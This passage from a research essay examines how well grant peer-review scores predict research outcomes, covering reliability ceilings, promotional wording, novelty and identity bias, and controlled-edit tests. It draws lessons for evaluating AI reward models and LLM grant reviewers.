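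The formula's last assumption also fails at NIH, because institute staff do not select on scores alone. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, Lindner and Nakamura counted 16 applications for every one funded, and staff presumably picked those that looked better than their scores. Li and Agha found that among the 1% of funded grants that scored worse than the 50th percentile, worse scores went with more citations, which suggests that staff chose these exceptions well. When they do, the correlation among funded grants understates how well scores would predict outcomes if every application were funded.

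### The ceiling from unreliable scores

Scores that would change with a different set of reviewers cannot correlate strongly with anything. If r_true is the correlation between error-free scores and an error-free measure of the outcome, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{scores}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

where each R is a reliability between 0 and 1. Even if r_true were 1 and the outcome measure had no error, the observed correlation could not exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. For a mean-score ICC of 0.50, which three of the five Norwegian and Austrian funders had, the ceiling is 0.71. For the reliability of 0.2 that Forscher and colleagues estimated for three reviewers of strong NIH proposals, it is 0.45.

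Chance also affects outcome measures. A paper may collect many citations because it appeared shortly before its field became popular. If citations had a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of a project's influence, the ceiling of 0.71 would fall to 0.50, and a correlation of 0.3 would be 60% of the maximum.

Researchers can estimate how well perfectly reliable scores would predict later results by dividing the correlation by the ceiling, which is the square root of the scores' reliability. With the illustrative full-range correlation of 0.19 and the mean-score ICC of 0.61 for a full range of applications, the estimate is 0.24. The reliability of 0.2 is low largely because it comes from strong proposals only, so using it here would wrongly correct for the restricted range twice.

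The 0.24 correlation is what a funder could achieve by averaging scores from a very large number of reviewers. A funder with three reviewers must rely on scores that correlate with later results at 0.19. The correction also does not remove biases that reviewers share.

### Revised projects and citation counts

Funded projects often differ somewhat from the proposals that reviewers scored, because applicants may correct a weak design or drop a flawed experiment while negotiating an award. Lindner and Nakamura found that applications with worse scores had larger cuts to their budgets and durations, and took this as a sign of more extensive revision. If revision improves the weaker projects most, it narrows the gap in results between weaker and stronger projects and makes the original scores look less predictive than they were.

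The budget cuts could have the opposite effect, because a project that receives less of the money it asked for may produce fewer papers, which would make the scores look more predictive. Fang and colleagues raise this possibility for applications funded despite missing the payline. The published correlations don't show which effect is larger.

Lindner and Nakamura also reject citations alone as a measure of scientific impact. Researchers often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and papers with large, statistically significant effects collect more citations than equally relevant papers with small or null effects. Some studies with more than 1,000 citations have turned out not to be reproducible. A funder that judged its reviewers by citations could favour those who pick exaggerated findings.

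These faults affect the correlation in different directions. Random variation in citations lowers it, as the ceiling formula shows, while tastes that reviewers and citing authors share raise it. If both groups like a fashionable method, reviewers will score it highly and authors will cite it, whether or not it works. Citations are partly a later form of approval from the same community, so a study that uses them partly tests whether early approval predicts later approval. Li and Agha's patent results reduce this problem a little, since companies hold most of those patents and have commercial reasons to care whether the research works.

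Approval and citations diverge considerably even when reviewers can read the finished work. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared review scores with monthly citation rates for papers on OpenReview, a website where many computer science conferences publish their reviews, and found only a weak relationship. The comparison covered only accepted papers with at least one citation, so restriction of range affects this result too.

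Lindner and Nakamura argued that a proper test would require funding projects at random from the full range of scores, carrying them out as proposed, and measuring whether the findings were valid as well as influential. In 2015, they wrote that nobody had yet done this.

### Whether specialists predict better

NIH's published percentiles combine the votes of a whole panel, so they can't show whether some reviewers predict better than others. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses individual reviewers' scores from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Reviewers gave these scores before any discussion, in 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted between 2012 and 2018. The researchers measured expertise by using a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's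 own papers, so the same reviewer could count as an expert on some proposals but not others.

Taken together, the scores predicted results weakly or not at all, but scores from reviewers close to the topic predicted them much better. When a reviewer of average expertise placed a proposal lower by one fifth of the ranking, the project later received 31% fewer citations. For a reviewer one standard deviation more expert, the difference was 52%. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence over funding, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores.

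Specialists also made larger errors on average, concentrated in their top scores. They were less accurate than non-experts when they gave the best scores, but more accurate when they gave poor ones. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate the importance of their own field, favour proposals that confirm their expectations, or promote their area strategically. A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. The funded projects that experts had scored produced less on every measure, whatever score they received. If projects in one group tend to do worse, low scores for that group will look accurate and high scores will look inflated, even if the reviewers are unbiased.

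The correction for selection is also open to question. Franzoni and colleagues first modelled which proposals won funding, then adjusted their results accordingly. This method requires a variable that affects funding but is otherwise unrelated to how well projects turn out, and they used the reviewer's workload that month. But workload depends largely on how many proposals a call attracts, and a popular call may attract stronger or weaker applicants than usual. Their findings also held in a simpler analysis without the correction.

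An earlier study by Li supports the same conclusion. She looked at NIH reviewers who had cited an applicant's work in their own papers, a sign that they worked on closely related questions. According to the American Economic Association, these reviewers were at least slightly better at predicting which projects would earn more citations.

### Cleaner tests

Funders choose reviewers for their expertise, so specialists may receive proposals that are easier or harder to judge. Assigning reviewers at random removes this problem. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly created 2,130 pairings of evaluators and proposals in a grant competition at a research university. Their experiment shows how reviewers' closeness to a topic affects their scores, but it did not test whether those scores predicted results. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of experiments in working peer-review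 systems, Boudreau (2026) notes that causal research on scientific evaluation remains limited.

A newer trial tests whether scientists predict a project's results better when it is close to their own work. In the plan registered as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025), each biomedical scientist has at least one proposal close to their own work and one further away, and is randomly assigned to evaluate one of the two kinds. They then predict the project's publications, citations, media and policy mentions, and clinical collaborations, and the researchers compare these predictions with the actual results. The plan calls for at least 490 evaluations. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026, but no results appear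 to be public as of early December. Even with random assignment, researchers cannot check predictions about projects that never ran.

Another approach is to have people review the proposals of finished projects and then check whether the findings can be reproduced. Dewi, DeVito and colleagues (2025) planned such a study in *Perception of Open Science Practices on Reproducibility Among Reviewers of Grant Proposals*. Two groups of mock reviewers would predict whether the findings could be reproduced, with only one group using a checklist of open science practices. The team expected an AUC of about 0.65 with the checklist and 0.50 without it. The reviewers made their predictions before the researchers tried to reproduce the main findings of one publication from each project.

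*Using an Open Science Checklist in Grant Proposal Reviews to Predict Reproducibility* reports that researchers could reproduce only 7 of 101 publications. Reviewers with the checklist expected 17 to be reproducible, and 2 of those were. Reviewers without it expected 76 to be reproducible, and 6 of those were. Random selections of 17 and 76 publications would have included about 1 and 5 reproducible ones, so neither group showed a clear ability to predict reproducibility. With only 7 reproducible publications, however, the study could have missed a modest ability.

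These results also show why overall accuracy, which counts correct predictions of both success and failure, can mislead. The checklist group was right about 80% of the time and the other group about 30%, but someone who always predicted failure would have been right 93% of the time. The checklist mostly made reviewers more pessimistic, which raised their accuracy because nearly every proposal failed.

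Cancer researchers were similarly optimistic that published laboratory experiments would replicate. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, they gave an average 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results did. Researchers with stronger citation records made more accurate forecasts, but because all five repeats failed, the more accurate forecasters were those who gave lower probabilities. Some repeats would have to succeed to test whether researchers can tell sound experiments from unsound ones.

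### What held-out accuracy measures in a reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preferences, which are human comparisons set aside before training. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that the evaluator picked. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, matched 72.8% of people's strong preferences. This test measures how well the model predicts approval, but it doesn't measure predictive validity, because no step checks how the answers turned out.

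The grant equivalent would be a program that reads NIH applications and predicts their percentile scores. If it predicted every score perfectly, its held-out accuracy would be 100%, but among applications in the top fifth, its predictions would correlate with later citations at only 0.09, the same as the actual scores.

A simple calculation shows how little improvement in held-out accuracy may achieve. Suppose evaluators pick the answer with the better outcome in 56% of pairs, and the reward model matches the evaluators in 75% of pairs. If the model's mismatches are unrelated to the evaluators' mistakes, the model favours the better outcome whenever both are right or both are wrong:

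$$0.75 \times 0.56 + 0.25 \times 0.44 = 0.53$$

Raising the match with evaluators from 75% to 100% would increase this only from 53% to 56%. The model could do better than that if the evaluators' mistakes are mostly idiosyncratic noise, which training partly averages out, or worse if it most easily learns a bias the evaluators share, such as a preference for tidy layout.

To measure predictive validity, developers need to follow up some answers and record what happened. For the insulation plans, they could have builders carry out both plans in similar houses and measure the damp after a winter. Following up advice that people can test quickly would be much cheaper. Developers can then calculate how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that worked better, which is the same kind of figure as Fang and colleagues' AUC.

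AI developers can avoid several of the problems that make grant studies hard to interpret. They can draw answers at random from the full range of reward scores, including answers the model would reject, so they don't have to correct for restriction of range. They can have people use each answer exactly as written, and have someone who hasn't seen the scores judge the result. Asking users later whether they liked the advice would only measure approval again, which is also the weakness of using citations to judge grants.

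The main difficulty is the number of cases needed. If the reward model truly favours the better outcome in 56% of pairs, a developer needs to follow up about 540 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate is 70%, about 50 pairs are enough.

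## Finding what moves scores besides quality

Reviewers' scores predict later results only weakly, partly because reviewers disagree at random. Scores may also depend on features that have little to do with how the research will turn out, such as the applicant's word choice or reputation. If reviewers share such a bias, measuring how much they agree won't reveal it, so researchers have to test each feature separately.

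### Promotional wording

In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined the full text of funded and unfunded grant applications: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2,649 to NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation. They counted uses of 139 words that earlier researchers had classed as promotional, such as "unique", "groundbreaking" and "revolutionary". The median application used about one per 100 words. Applications with more of these words were funded more often, both at the foundation and at the two US agencies, which the team analysed together. This held after they controlled for factors such as the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants.

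*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimated how the share of promotional words in 11,535 biomedical applications related to their odds of funding, which are the chance of funding divided by the chance of rejection. Among similar applications, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47% higher odds at the Novo Nordisk Foundation (odds ratio 1.47, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.71) and 51% higher odds at NIH (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.11).

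A difference of one percentage point in the share of promotional words is large. In a typical foundation proposal of 2,800 words, it means using 56 promotional words instead of 28. Applications varied much less than this, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A difference of one standard deviation goes with 17% higher odds (1.47^0.4 ≈ 1.17). For an application with the foundation's average success rate of 17.4%, that would mean a chance of 19.7%, while a full percentage point would mean 23.6%.

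Before any adjustment, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications to the foundation and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word per proposal. If the percentages are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen funded application would have a higher percentage than a randomly chosen rejected one only about 53% of the time. The two papers also share lead researchers and many applications, so they are not independent evidence.

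Promotional words might sway reviewers, or researchers with better ideas might describe them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They scored each foundation proposal for innovativeness by how unusual its combination of cited work was. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with an innovativeness score 1.4 points higher, compared with a median of 8.0. Papers from funded projects whose proposals had more promotional words also appeared in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often a journal's papers are cited. The average impact factor was 8.6 for proposals with 2% promotional words and 6.9 for those with 1%. The team used impact factors to estimate future citations because recent papers had not had time to collect their own.

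Funded projects whose proposals used more promotional words did better in journals than other funded projects. This is some evidence that the words weren't merely carrying weak proposals over the funding threshold, because those projects should then have done worse. However, someone who writes a promotional proposal will probably write promotional papers too, and journal editors may like the same words that grant reviewers like.

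The innovativeness result is weaker support because innovativeness scores had no significant link with funding in the same data. Measured innovativeness therefore can't explain why applications with more promotional words did better, although reviewers may have noticed a kind of originality that the scores don't capture.

These correlations cannot show whether wording itself affects scores, because applicants choose the words and the project together. Statistical controls can adjust only for what someone has recorded, and nobody has recorded how good the ideas were. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to describe the same project in different words and assign the versions to reviewers at random.

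Peng and colleagues did part of this by computer, replacing promotional words with neutral synonyms and using a language model to measure how positive the text sounded. Replacing all of the promotional words made 92% of the NIH proposals sound less positive. That is expected, because the replacements were chosen to be neutral, and it doesn't show how a reviewer would score the proposal.

The substitutions also show how hard it is to change the wording without changing the substance. One replaced "revolutionary innovation" with "different innovation", which is a weaker claim. The list of promotional words includes "reproducible", "international" and "interdisciplinary", which often state facts. A fair test would leave every factual claim and its strength unchanged, along with the length, the layout and the applicant's details.

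### Novelty and risk

Experimenters can't make a project riskier or more novel without changing its substance. Reviewers also have good reason to consider risk, since a project that will probably fail is less likely to influence its field. A lower score for a risky project shows bias only if reviewers deduct more than the risk justifies.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes the randomised grant competition mentioned earlier, in which 142 medical researchers each scored 15 proposals drawn at random from 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names. The team compared subject keywords to measure how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own publications. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores were about 0.9 points higher for the most distant pairings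 than for the closest. The standard error was 0.33, so the true difference could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that specialists notice more real flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. For example, the effect did not vary significantly with seniority, and reviewers did not react unusually strongly to the proposals closest to their own work. But even if specialists are right to be harsher, two equally good proposals can receive different scores because one happened to get more specialists. AI developers could have the same problem if they pool numerical scores from specialists and generalists. Choices between two answers to the same question are less affected, because the same person judges both.

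The study is also often cited as evidence that reviewers penalise novelty. The team measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. After adjustment, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty.

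This estimate is much less secure than the one for closeness. Random assignment of reviewers doesn't help, because a proposal is equally novel whoever reviews it. The analysis used 689 scores from at most 72 proposals and included a separate adjustment for each topic keyword. Without adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments reveal a penalty that other differences between proposals had hidden. With so few proposals, though, the result may depend heavily on which adjustments they made. They also can't rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects.

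In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) separate risk from novelty. They studied 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and equivalent NIH grants between 1980 and 2015, and checked whether NIH renewed each grant. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth on four measures.

| Measure of risk taking | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
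|---|---|---|
| Results were extreme, whether good or bad | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work disrupted earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from their own earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topic differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Novelty, by contrast, was associated with higher renewal rates. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier novelty result, because every grant here had already won funding and reviewers could see what it had produced.

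Renewal is an imperfect measure of reviewers' attitudes to risk. An investigator who has moved to a new topic may not apply to renew the old grant, and a panel that turns down a project with very poor results may be responding to the failure rather than the risk. Still, Azoulay and Greenblatt offer some evidence that the penalty is too harsh. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, as one would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard. In a revised summary of the paper, they add that the penalty is sharper for new investigators.

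*Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022) tested reviewers' reactions more directly by varying the risks and weaknesses described in mock reviewers' comments. Participants' scores depended more on a proposal's risks than on its strengths. But participants were reacting to another reviewer's description of the risks, and might have weighed them differently if they had found them in a proposal themselves.

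Some people argue that funders could support bolder research by favouring projects that divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 NIH-funded scientists to rank sets of four projects. Each project had a real title and abstract and 30 invented review scores. The scientists mostly followed the average score, and raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. When averages were equal, they slightly preferred projects with more varied scores, and raising the variance by one standard deviation increased the chance by 1.8 percentage points. This preference was stronger for projects closer to their own research.

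This result concerns disagreement, and reviewers can disagree about a proposal that isn't risky. The result would also be hard to use in practice. If scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 30 scores has a standard error of about a quarter of the true variance. With three scores, a common number for a real application, the standard error is as large as the true variance, so a funder that rewarded disagreement among three reviewers would mostly be rewarding noise.

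### The applicant's identity

The best-known evidence of identity bias in grant review is Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold's 1997 analysis of fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. They found that a woman needed about 2.5 times the scientific output of the average man to receive the same score for competence. Applicants with ties to a member of the review committee also scored better.

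Studies like this compare different people's applications, which may differ in ways that publication counts miss. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that men used slightly more promotional words than women (1.0% against 0.9%). At the odds ratio for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, however, that difference would raise men's odds of funding by only about 4%.

Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, instead had reviewers score the same applications with and without the applicant's identity. Of the 1,200 NIH applications, 400 came from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists matched on earlier scores and other characteristics, and 400 from randomly selected White scientists. For each application, three reviewers scored the original and three others scored a version without names and institutions.

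When reviewers could see applicants' identities, the matched White applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations better than the Black applicants. Redaction cut the gap to 0.10 because it worsened the White applicants' scores, while the Black applicants' scores did not change.

Part of the original gap may come from the matching. The matched White applicants averaged 4.34 in their original reviews, against 3.94 for the random White group (lower is better). Because scores are noisy, a group selected for unusually poor scores will tend to do better with new reviewers. This effect should be much smaller for the Black applicants, since the sample included nearly 80% of their applications from that period. But the matched White applicants would have the same advantage in both formats, so it can't explain why redaction halved the gap.

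Nakamura and colleagues discuss two explanations. Reviewers may have given some White applicants extra credit for their reputation or institution, or the redaction may have damaged the applications, which applicants had written expecting reviewers to know who they were. Reviewers are also supposed to consider the investigators and their institution, so redaction removes relevant information along with any source of bias. It also didn't fully hide the applicants' identities, since reviewers still named the right person or research group 21% of the time.

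A narrower test is to change only the applicant's name, which the larger NIH reliability experiment described earlier was designed to do. In that experiment, reported in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) gave each proposal four versions, with names suggesting a White man, a White woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They found little or no bias by race or gender, and concluded that any remaining effect must be negligible.

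The two experiments are compatible, since redaction hides the applicant's institution and reputation as well as the race and gender a name can suggest. The name experiment covered only initial reviews, so bias could still affect panel discussions or funding decisions. In UW–Madison's *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews*, Cox explains that bias is less likely when people have plenty of information, take their time and must account for their decisions. The finding of no bias may therefore not apply to AI labelers who choose quickly between two answers and give no reasons.

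### How to run a controlled-edit test

In a controlled-edit test, an experimenter changes one feature of a proposal, such as the name on it, keeps the substance the same, and compares evaluators' scores for the two versions. The same procedure works for AI answers.

1. Choose one feature to test, and a sample of items from the full range of quality.
2. Write a second version of each item that differs only in that feature. For wording, add promotional words to some items and remove them from others.
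3. Ask people who know the subject to check that both versions make the same claims with the same strength. Don't tell them which version is the original.
4. Assign evaluators to versions at random, so that nobody scores both versions of the same item.
5. For each item, subtract the original's average score from the edited version's, reversing the sign where the edit removed the feature. Then average these differences over all items.
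6. Repeat the test with a neutral paraphrase. If this moves scores just as much, rewriting itself may be responsible.

The earlier equation for a score (quality q plus shared bias b plus idiosyncratic noise e) shows why the test works. Over n items, the average difference between versions is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\left(b_j^{\text{edited}}-b_j^{\text{original}}\right)+\left(\bar e_j^{\text{edited}}-\bar e_j^{\text{original}}\right)\right]$$

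Both versions have the same quality, so quality cancels when their scores are compared. The noise shrinks as more evaluators take part, leaving the effect of the edited feature on shared bias. The test can therefore detect a bias that shows up as agreement in reliability statistics, without waiting for the projects to finish.

Detecting small effects still takes many reviews. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after removing average differences between proposals and between reviewers. With that much noise, an experimenter would need about 45 reviews of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 500 for a 0.3-point effect.

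Testing a reward model is much easier than testing human reviewers, because it can score thousands of pairs of texts and normally gives the same text the same score each time. Developers might start with edits that change length or style but not substance. If such an edit raises the reward by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that evaluators would choose the edited version 62% of the time.

An evaluator that gave every item the same score would pass all of these tests, so experimenters also need edits that damage the substance without changing the presentation. For the house insulation plan, a developer could tidy the layout in one version and add the mistake that traps damp in another. If the tidier layout raises the score by more than the mistake lowers it, a well-presented plan with the mistake could score higher than a sound but untidy one.

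A controlled edit can show that a feature affects scores, but the feature may still be informative about quality in unedited applications. If applicants with better ideas use more promotional words, a reviewer who responds to those words could predict results slightly better than one who ignores them. To check this, researchers need outcomes from applications whose authors chose their own words. The answer may also change once applicants learn that promotional words raise scores.

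### Planted flaws in six proposals

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six computer science grant proposals submitted to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, and applied 42 edits that each introduced one flaw. They used GPT-OSS-20B as the reviewer because they could run this small language model on their own machines and keep the proposals confidential.

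The team tried three ways of using the model: reviewing the whole proposal at once, reviewing groups of sections separately, and simulating a council of five reviewers with different priorities, such as cost or ethics, whose reviews a chair then combined. Three other language models judged whether each review criticised the planted flaw. On a sample of 50 cases, two of these judges agreed with a human annotator every time.

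Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the planted flaws, counting partial detections as half. The table gives the share of reviews that clearly identified each kind of flaw, calculated from the published counts.

| Kind of flaw | Example of an edit | Whole proposal | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Change the aims of the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | Raise computing costs from £2,400 to £120,000 | 26% | 36% | 25% |
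| Timeline | Extend the project beyond the call's limit | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | Replace the main stakeholders with irrelevant ones | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Competency | Delete evidence of the team's technical skills | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | Remove the explanations of acronyms | 1% | 15% | 2% |

The model was best at spotting a mismatch between the proposal and the funding call. But the team created these mismatches by editing the call, and suggests that the model may have noticed that the edited calls differed from the usual form, since funding calls were probably common in its training data. These results don't show that it would be equally good at spotting flaws in a proposal.

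The model detected almost none of the clarity flaws, although human reviewers often raise such problems. It never flagged unexplained acronyms or missing connecting phrases. Thorne and colleagues think it inferred the meaning from context. That is useful when a model is answering a question, but a reviewer should notice when a text leaves its readers too much to work out.

The council of five reviewers did no better than a single reading, although it processed more than seven times as much text. All five were the same model with different instructions, so they probably missed most of the same things.

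Reviewing by section worked best, but it also produced scores about 1.2 points lower on EPSRC's six-point scale. A reviewer who complains about everything will catch more planted flaws. The judges were told to ignore generic criticism, which helps, but a stronger check is to count how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the unedited proposal. A reviewer who criticises the budget just as often before anyone inflates it hasn't detected the edit.

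These systems' scores were so inconsistent that it would be difficult to compare scores before and after an edit. When the model read the whole proposal at once, repeated scores for the same text had a variance of 0.80. The difference between one score for the original and one for the edited version would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from noise alone. Averaging five scores for each version would reduce this to about 0.6, which could still hide a moderate effect in any one proposal.

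The detection rates come from one small model and six proposals from a single university, so they are weak evidence about today's leading models. Human reviewers did not assess the same edited proposals, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more of the flaws. The method generalises more easily than the rates, and a developer could use it on any AI judge whose preferences will train a reward model.

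One edit, which removed signs of novelty, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as substance. For example, it shortened "We develop a novel framework" to "The framework". Thorne and colleagues treat this as damage to the proposal, but "novel" is also on Peng and colleagues' list of promotional words, which are meant to be replaceable without losing information. If a score falls after this edit, Thorne's team could take it as a sign of careful reviewing, and Peng's team as an effect of wording. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether reviewers learn anything from the word that they couldn't learn from the rest of the proposal.

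## Working out what a model trained on approval learns

The earlier score equation, in which a score s is quality q plus shared bias b plus idiosyncratic noise e, helps to work out which of the three a reward model learns from its labels. Training supplies only the text of each item, x, and its score. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for a text is the average score of items with the same features:

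$$\hat{s}(x) = E[s \mid x] = E[q \mid x] + E[b \mid x]$$

The noise averages zero whatever the text contains, so it disappears, but the bias remains because it depends on features that recur from item to item, such as layout or confident wording.

Suppose half the answers in a dataset have a tidy layout, and scores for otherwise similar answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition. With one label for each of N answers, the standard error of the estimated layout effect is 2 × 1.7/√N, which is 0.34 points with 100 labels and 0.034 with 10,000. If evaluators give tidy answers an extra 0.3 points, a model could hardly detect this from 100 labels but would learn it accurately from 10,000. The same applies to features that make answers better, so more labels improve the prediction of approval but don't change how much approval depends on quality.

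Noise and bias also have different effects when evaluators choose between two answers. If 73% of evaluators prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry score gap between them is about 1. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, A's share falls to 64% and the gap falls to 0.57, but A still ranks first. If instead two fifths of the people who would have chosen A pick B because of its layout, A's share falls to 44% and B ranks first.

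Labelers' personal habits are noise only when the labels come from many people. If one labeler supplies a third of the labels and dislikes long answers, that dislike recurs throughout the data, and the model learns a weaker version of it.

### Agreement and accuracy can come apart

Take a single-review ICC of 0.23, and suppose that quality accounts for half of the shared variance and bias for the other half, with no correlation between them. If one reviewer's scores have a total variance of 1, then q and b each have a variance of 0.115 and e has 0.77. One reviewer's correlation with quality is

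$$\sqrt{\frac{0.115}{0.115+0.115+0.77}} \approx 0.34$$

A perfect predictor of average approval would output q + b, so its correlation with quality would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.115}{0.115+0.115}} \approx 0.71$$

If all the parts are normally distributed, the reviewer would pick the better of two random proposals 61% of the time and the model 75%.

On held-out labels, the same model's correlation with any one reviewer's scores would be √0.23, or 0.48, and it would match that reviewer's choice in only 66% of pairs. No model could do better without information about the individual reviewer. A developer might reject this model for low accuracy, although it picks the better proposal more often than the reviewers who supplied its labels do.

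*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) argues that low agreement between reviewers limits how closely any outside system can agree with them. This is correct, but a model can agree with reviewers more closely than they agree with each other. If reviewers correlate with each other at 0.23, a model can correlate with one of them at up to 0.48, and with the average of three at up to 0.69. The limit applies only to agreement with reviewers, not to how accurately a model can judge quality.

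The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| ICC, one review | Share of shared variance that is quality | One reviewer's correlation with quality | Perfect predictor's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.23 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 0.23 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The last column depends only on the share that is quality. Higher agreement reduces the number of labels a developer needs but doesn't raise the accuracy the model can eventually reach. Evaluators with an ICC of 0.80 whose agreement comes mostly from a shared bias would train a worse model than evaluators with an ICC of 0.23 who share little bias.

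Grant studies have measured the quantity in the first column. The Norwegian Research Council's ICC was 0.23. In a study of UK applications described below, the correlation between reviewers averaged 0.24 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 across funding calls. The 50% share is an assumption, and no grant study has measured it.

Citations allow a rough check of the 50% figure. The illustrative NIH calculation earlier suggested that scores free of reviewer noise would correlate with later citations at about 0.24. Squaring this gives a share of about 6%, or about 12% if citations have a reliability of 0.5. The corrections are uncertain and citations are a poor measure of quality, but these results suggest that 50% is too high.

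The example also assumes that quality and bias are uncorrelated. If better proposals tend to have the features reviewers like, approval predicts quality better. With a correlation of 0.3 between q and b, the 0.71 rises to 0.81.

Real models predict average approval imperfectly. If a model captures quality and bias equally well, its correlation with quality is its correlation with average approval multiplied by 0.71. It therefore predicts quality better than one reviewer does when its correlation with average approval exceeds 0.48. This threshold is the square root of the ICC, so it doesn't depend on the unknown share. Developers can check whether a model meets it without outcome data, by testing whether the model correlates with individual reviewers more strongly than the reviewers correlate with each other.

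### AI scores for real grant applications

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a check. The researchers used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, to score 2,267 applications from 2023. The applications went to two UK public funders, EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The researchers gave the models the funders' assessment criteria but did not train them on past scores.

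The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, using the average of ten scores from differently worded prompts for each application. Its rank correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.26. The table compares the model with individual reviewers and with individual members of the panels that later assessed shortlisted applications.

| Funding call | Applications | Model and reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and panellist | Two panellists |
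|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Average of calls | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model does somewhat worse than a single reviewer in every call. Dividing its 0.19 by the square root of 0.24 suggests a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the average score from a very large number of reviewers, compared with roughly 0.5 for a single reviewer. The model might have done better with the full application, because it received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the funders' criteria also covered the team, ethics and costs.

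The larger gap with panellists is harder to interpret. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists agree more because they use the scale more consistently. However, panellists also read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Part of the 0.38 may therefore come from shared reading material that the model never received, rather than from better judgement of quality.

The model's scores were useful only for ranking. In the first EPSRC call, reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, while the model's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder that applied the same cutoff to both would make very different decisions. The model put two random applications in the same order as the average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time.

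Sandström and Thelwall had earlier tested similar models on 142 of the Swedish fellowship applications from the 1990s that Wennerås and Wold made famous. The best correlation with average expert scores was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B reading only titles and summaries. With the full text, it was 0.24. With so few applications, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference may be due to chance. On average, the models' scores correlated with each other at 0.34 but with the experts' scores at only 0.22. The models may share responses to the text that the experts lack, although noise in the experts' scores would also lower their correlation with the models.

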